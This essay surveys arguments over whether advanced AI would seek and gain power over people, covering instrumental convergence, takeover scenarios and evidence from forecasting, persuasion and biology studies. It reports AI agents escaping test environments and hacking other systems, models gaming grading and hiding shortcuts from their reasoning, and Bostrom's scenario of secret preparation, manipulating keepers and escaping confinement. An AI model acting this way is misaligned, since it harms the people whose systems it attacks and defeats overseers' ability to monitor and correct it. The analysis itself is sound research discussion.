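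Money illustrates the difference between these three claims. It is useful for almost anything, and most people work to get some. But few people rob banks, even when they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. An existential catastrophe requires the third claim to be true, while Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence includes only the first two.

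The analogy with people relies on their scruples, and whether AI would have any is part of the dispute. Thorstad therefore also discusses the argument that AI will be misaligned. He accepts that some misalignment is likely, but points out that even a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. Disempowering humanity would take far worse misalignment, such as caring very little about what happens to people.

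Thorstad doubts that systems that understand human morality would turn out that way. Russell imagined a superintelligence that gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to test cancer drugs. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose that it was superintelligent and had the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, its answer suggested sensible research and ruled out giving people tumours, on the grounds that its purpose would be to save lives and reduce suffering.

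That is good evidence that an AI wouldn't take its instructions absurdly literally because it didn't understand what people meant. It is weaker evidence about what an AI would do. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so even though they could probably have explained why hacking strangers is wrong.

Thorstad objects to using the theorems to support the third claim because they are mostly about avoiding shutdown. A system that was already trying to take over would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, but wanting to stay on doesn't give a system a reason to take over. Turner and colleagues' conjecture about resources would close this gap, but they haven't proved it. Thorstad also argues that an agent could use power in their sense to save whales or benefit humanity.

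His next objection is a thought experiment called Dreamland. Suppose engineers replace the single state behind the left-hand door with seven. In each, the agent is locked away where it can do no harm, counting sheep in a slightly different way, and it can move freely among them. Seven of the ten outcomes are now on the left, so by the same reasoning as before, 70% of agents with random goals would choose to be locked away. If that prediction is good, engineers can easily prevent power-seeking by adding harmless states. If it isn't, because any sensible agent would see little difference between the seven states and being switched off, then counting states is not a good way to predict what agents would do.

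This is a serious problem for the theorems, because the answer depends on how somebody chose to divide up the world. A defender could plausibly reply that control over the outside world affects many more of the things goals are usually about than any amount of sheep-counting does. But that is a claim about which goals AI will have, and rearranging rewards can't establish it.

Thorstad's last objection is that rearranged goals don't influence an agent that doesn't have them. He would help an old lady cross the street rather than rob her. Most ways of rearranging his values would favour some crime against her, because there are many he could commit, but that doesn't make him likely to commit any. He expects the same of a superintelligence with reasonably good training. If training is bad enough, the comparison fails, but then the danger comes from the bad training rather than from the number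 of alternatives.

### When power would be worth the risk

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to identify what is right in the idea that they will. He considers agents that maximise expected utility, which means they choose whatever gives the best result on average, judged by their own preferences. In his framework, an agent gains power when it can bring about a wider range of results, or is more likely to succeed in bringing them about.

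He proves that if one position is better than another for influencing events in every direction, every such agent will choose the better position unless the agent is indifferent among all outcomes. Money, energy and computing power are rough examples, since they help with nearly any project. The agent will even accept a small risk to get them. Survival is usually another example, because an agent that stays alive can still choose to do nothing.

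But real choices usually involve trade-offs, and Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options in a way that predicts what agents with unknown goals will do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving the rest at a sixth each. The table shows how likely each of two agents is to get an outcome it likes.

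| Agent | Rules out one outcome | Boosts one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Likes three of the four outcomes equally | 100% | 83% |
| Likes only one | 33% | 50% |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the option that best protects it from the one outcome it dislikes, while an agent that is hard to please prefers the option that gives it the best chance of the one outcome it likes. When these options differ, no single ranking of them by power would predict both agents' choices.

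These trade-offs largely disappear when an agent could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power is the best possible position for getting whatever an agent wants, and near-absolute power is almost as good. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be a much better guide to the behavior of agents that have a good chance of gaining such power. It would predict little in a world with many strong rivals, where seeking power was dangerous and meant giving up other things. Whether any AI could gain that much power is a separate question. An agent might also object to power-seeking in itself, and then it might not seek power even if it could do so safely.

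Gaining power doesn't always mean taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody loses anything. People would probably not be so deferential to an AI that wanted something they didn't, and they might switch it off or build a rival. But conflict would also depend on whether the AI could get most of what it wanted without fighting them.

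So there is good reason to think that many goals would give a capable agent some incentive to gain power. But it would go as far as disempowering humanity only if it judged that the gain outweighed the drawbacks and the risk of failure, and if nothing else it valued was important enough to stop it. An agent with a single enormous goal and no concern for people might well meet those conditions, but they would be very hard to meet for an agent with modest tasks and ordinary scruples.

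### What current models do

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google reported that its model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so. In rare cases during training, the model tried to game its grading. Reuters reported in December that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

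Some of this behavior fits instrumental convergence. An agent pursuing a high score has a reason to break into the program that awards it, and breaking into other computers can help achieve many goals. The Hugging Face agents' attacks on targets unrelated to their task are harder to explain as a sensible means to any goal.

Critics of behavioural tests think researchers often read too much into the results. Models have learned from many stories about rogue AI, so one that resists its operators in an invented scenario may just be continuing a familiar plot. Confusing instructions could also cause resistance. If a developer tells a model to finish a job no matter what and also to accept being shut down, its failure to stop may only show that it prioritised the wrong instruction.

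These criticisms apply much better to staged scenarios than to the break-ins. The owner of a hacked computer has the same problem whether the agent was playing a part, misunderstood its task or wanted something. The cause matters more for predicting what later systems will do. Clearer instructions should fix a misunderstanding, but a lasting goal could become more dangerous as the system becomes more capable. Clark considers it an open question whether the leading models represent being shut down as undesirable at all.

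Reading a model's written reasoning might help to tell these causes apart, but that reasoning can be incomplete. In one training run described in Google's report, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Training can therefore make a model look better behaved by teaching it not to mention what it is doing.

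MIRI's point that a safe test can't offer a system a real chance of taking over also applies here, and the door example shows how much it could matter. If the right-hand door opened only 1% of the time, fewer than 1% of agents with random goals would try it. If it opened 90% of the time, about 68% would, even though their goals hadn't changed.

Real systems don't have random goals, so those percentages aren't forecasts. Today's models may behave well because they have values that would survive a great increase in capability, or because they lack the opportunity to behave badly. Their bad behaviour is no easier to extrapolate. Developers might train it away within a few generations, or more capable systems might keep the same faults and hide them better.

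## Whether greater intelligence would give a system power over people

A system with a reason to seek power and no scruples about doing so would still have to get it. People who expect it to succeed point to the power that intelligence has given humans over other species. Critics answer that people owe their power to tools and institutions, which an AI would have to build, steal or be given.

### Gorillas and the decisive strategic advantage

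A gorilla is much stronger than a person, but its brain is only about a third the size. Whether gorillas survive now depends far more on what people do than on what gorillas do. Stuart Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the prospect that more intelligent machines could put humanity in the same position, and Nick Bostrom makes the same comparison in *Superintelligence*. People wanted the timber, farmland and minerals in the places where gorillas lived, and never set out to subdue the gorillas themselves.

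The analogy with humans' power over gorillas is weaker than it looks because of the timing. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, and for nearly all of that time it was little threat to gorillas. It became a threat because its tools and knowledge accumulated, not because its brain changed. But gorillas accumulated nothing comparable over the same period, so intelligence clearly mattered, even if its effect took a long time to appear. An AI might not need as long, since it could start with everything people have written and many of the machines they have built. The analogy shows that a gap in intelligence can become a gap in power, but not how large the gap in intelligence must be.

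Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Whether one project could get that far ahead depends on how fast AI is improving. If the leading project is six months ahead of its nearest rival, its system would be about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's if capability, on some suitable measure, doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

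A country or system with such an advantage might not use it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't try to conquer the world, though historians can argue about whether it could have. Bostrom thought people hold back because they fear the consequences, disagree among themselves and rarely put one goal above everything else. He worried that a superintelligence might have none of these inhibitions.

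He also listed six abilities that could give an AI power. The last column of the table is not part of his list.

| Ability | How it could bring power | What the AI would still depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Improving its own intelligence | It could acquire the other five abilities | Computing power, and time to test changes |
| Strategy | It could reach distant goals despite clever opponents | Information about those opponents |
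| Social manipulation | It could recruit supporters, talk its keepers into releasing it, or sway governments | People who will listen |
| Hacking | It could steal money and computing power, escape confinement, or seize infrastructure | Connected machines with security flaws |
| Technology research | It could design weapons or surveillance systems | Laboratories, factories and materials |
| Economic productivity | It could earn money to buy influence, services and hardware | Customers, and some way to hold money |

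A system wouldn't need all six at the start. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, it first improves itself, then prepares in secret, and acts openly only once people can no longer stop it.

The evidence is clearest for hacking. Besides the break-ins by escaped agents, Genewein and colleagues mention an AI project that found nearly a thousand flaws in the core of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers. Each flaw could let someone with limited access to a machine gain more control over it. The AI also drafted repairs, so the same ability could help defenders if they install the repairs in time.

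### Capability and power

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the concern should be power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. People today have almost the same bodies and brains as their prehistoric ancestors, but technology has enabled them to alter the planet's climate. This makes them "superintelligent" by their ancestors' standards.

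Narayanan and Kapoor divide the route to disaster into two steps: an AI's growing capability gives it power, and that power leads to a loss of human control. People who fear superintelligence tend to think nobody can prevent the first step, so they put their hopes in alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on preventing the first step. For example, a highly capable accounting system could operate without permission to move money.

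This is also why Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent. The usual picture places a mouse, a chimpanzee, a person and a superintelligence along one line. They object that the line has no agreed scale and that the picture leaves out tools. People can use AI, so the fair comparison is between an AI and people who have AI to help them. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which the AI would be more intelligent. They still accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely.

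Chess is a difficult case for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument in "AI as Normal Technology." They concede that a person working with a chess program can hardly do better than play whatever move it recommends, so in such a field "people with AI" keep up with AI only by obeying it. They answer that few fields resemble chess, which rewards very fast calculation. Where a real job does need superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part and people stay in charge of the whole. Narayanan's slides on the essay, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published, separate limits on computation, as in chess, from limits inherent in the task, as in writing, and from missing knowledge, as in medical research. A faster or cleverer mind has an obvious advantage only where computation is the limit.

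Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore depends on how far AI could surpass the most capable people. They make testable predictions about two abilities, forecasting and persuading people to act against their own interests, and expect AI to have almost no room to surpass the best people at either. Both abilities would be very useful for gaining power. Researchers have since tested AI on forecasting and on something close to this kind of persuasion.

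### Forecasting

Some uncertainty remains however clever the forecaster is. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose that, on the available evidence, a candidate has a 70% chance of winning. Over many such elections, a perfect forecaster would say 70% and score 0.21 on average, while a good one who said 60% would score 0.22. If most political questions are like this, even a superintelligence could beat trained people only slightly using the same evidence. But an AI with more evidence, from reading every local newspaper or hacking both campaigns, might know enough to say 95%.

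In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events. There are two good objections to this comparison. First, the superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison relies on statistical adjustment. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raises this objection, though the company sells superforecasters' services and has an interest in the answer. Second, participants could see the market price for each market question. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark, human or AI, reliably beat that price, so two forecasters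 can look equally good simply by staying close to it.

A Metaculus tournament avoids the first problem because its professionals answer the same new questions as the AI systems. The table gives the AI team's score per question against the professionals. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
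| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the summer difference is far too small to distinguish from luck. The four best individual forecasters were still people. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that, as of 20 August, a bot was leading another Metaculus competition that summer. He had doubted a year earlier that language models could compete with the best forecasters, and he now works with an AI forecasting company.

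Trained people have lost the clear lead they had in 2025, but AI hasn't pulled far ahead of them. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect AI to level off at about this point. Someone who disagrees with them would expect the same scores in 2026, because AI has to match people before it can far surpass them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* suggests that another year should give a good idea of which view is right, and that two years should be decisive.

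AI forecasts are so cheap that they could bring power even if they were only as accurate as human ones. Astral Codex Ten got one in five minutes for $8, whereas a team of human superforecasters might take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars. The founder of one forecasting company said that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. He didn't expect to repeat this, because the AI had already taken the easy money and competitors now had similar systems. His answer fits Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction, since the AI was as capable as before but could win no more than other people were prepared to lose.

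The questions in these tournaments are also mostly about what will happen, whereas a strategist needs to know what would happen if it took a particular action. In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) listed such conditional forecasts among the abilities that still need testing.

### Persuasion

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four randomised experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. In most groups, the best human persuaders could win up to £1,000.

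| Human persuaders | Preparation | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | None | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, studying the AI that beat them | 4.1 |

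No individual human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It answered almost instantly with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

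The tie partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since it suggests that the AI's advantage came more from making more arguments than from arguing better than trained people. But they had also said that human slowness is irrelevant in most areas. Here it seems to have made most of the difference, and an AI in the real world wouldn't have to slow down to match people.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, compared with a conversation on another subject. Donating cost participants money, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed a similar test with a £20 bonus, arguing that people often give to charity anyway. Persuading people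 to give an extra 21 pence to charity is also very different from persuading an engineer to disable a safety system. The prediction remains untested in such high-stakes cases, where it matters most, and it would be hard to test ethically.

The effects also faded. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Fading would make it much harder for an AI to build a lasting political movement, but it would hardly matter if the AI only needed to persuade an employee for the minute it takes to reveal a password.

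The experiments ended in May 2026, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested. The human persuaders also could not use AI, whereas a political party facing an AI persuader could run its own, as Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison would suggest. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the advantage might then pass to the companies that supply both sides, because those companies could decide which positions their models argue for.

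### Laboratory biology

One common fear is that AI will let people without training make biological weapons. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested part of that fear in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models without the usual safety filters. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that resembled the steps for producing a virus. Nobody showed them how to use the equipment or told them which materials they needed.

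Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). With so few completions, the trial couldn't have detected a moderate difference in either direction. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks and got further through nearly all the intermediate steps. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

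The result was very different for work at a desk. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and computer tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The contrast supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that a large gain in capability on paper may bring only a small gain in what someone can do in the world.

The laboratory result is probably the most outdated of the three. The models often recommended the wrong materials in 2025, and their successors should make fewer such mistakes, though better advice may help less with poor manual technique. The trial also measured what AI could do for beginners, so it doesn't show what a much more capable system could do with laboratory robots, or with experienced technicians who didn't know what they were working on.

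### Limits that no intelligence removes

Genewein and colleagues write that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", and they list several kinds of limit.

Many experiments can't be hurried. Even a speed superintelligence would have to wait for a bacterial culture to grow. Good simulations can replace some experiments, but weather, living bodies and whole economies are hard to simulate precisely enough. Factories and power stations also take time to build.

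Other problems need too much computation. A common type of encryption key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or about 10⁷⁷, which is far too many for any computer to try, and an almost-correct key is useless. For most practical problems, though, an approximate answer is good enough. A van can visit forty addresses in about 8 × 10⁴⁷ orders, but ordinary routing software quickly finds a very good one. An attacker can often avoid the hard problem by stealing the key instead of calculating it. Some of the supposed limits are also only conjectures. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain logic puzzles must take to solve.

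Chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow rapidly, are hard to predict for another reason. Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every two days. To forecast twenty days further ahead with the same accuracy, you would need measurements about a thousand times as precise, and another twenty days would take about a million times the original precision. *The Power of Intelligence* argues that human brains limit prediction in a similar way, so that even unlimited intelligence couldn't predict in detail what people will do. That would defeat any plan that relied on a long chain of exact predictions, but it would matter less to a system that can watch what happens and adjust, as a pilot does in turbulence.

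None of these limits lies at the human level, and they also apply to people. They rule out an all-powerful machine, but a system doesn't need to be close to all-powerful to defeat a less skilled opponent bound by the same physics. Genewein and colleagues admit that their list doesn't easily settle whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible. The limits make some takeover stories less plausible, especially those in which an AI invents and builds a whole new industry within days.

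### Power that people hand over

An AI that defeated humanity would also have to keep itself running afterwards. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, describes a debate about when AI could manage without people, operating its own mines, factories and power supply. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, thinks this could happen within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge is unwritten. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on that knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that capable systems might quickly work out the rest by experimenting. Both would watch the progress of humanoid robots.

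Until then, AI needs people, but a system can depend on people and still have power over them. Most human power works this way. A president, for example, has power because other people carry out instructions to collect taxes or fly bombers. An AI could get power in the same way if people gave it authority, as they would in the gradual loss of control that some researchers fear. It would then not need to prepare in secret or have a decisive strategic advantage.

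Narayanan and Kapoor recognise the temptation to let AI handle ever larger tasks from start to finish. They also accept that requiring a person to approve every decision doesn't work well, because either the person approves everything without proper review or the business loses customers to a less careful competitor. They rely instead on ordinary engineering controls, and expect the market to help, because poorly controlled AI will make so many costly mistakes that people will be discouraged from giving up too much control.

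That check works when the mistakes are visible and harm the people who delegated. A company whose AI loses money will take back control. If the AI makes money for ten years, the company will probably give it more authority, whether the system is trustworthy or waiting for a better opportunity. Greater reliability, which every developer is trying to achieve, therefore weakens the check.

People don't always defer to AI, even when they admire it. Astral Codex Ten praised the new forecasting systems, then asked two of them how likely the United States and China were to agree on a verified treaty to slow down AI. Their forecasts were 1% and 2.2%. The author had hoped for higher odds, decided the question was probably outside the systems' expertise, and continued to support the treaty.
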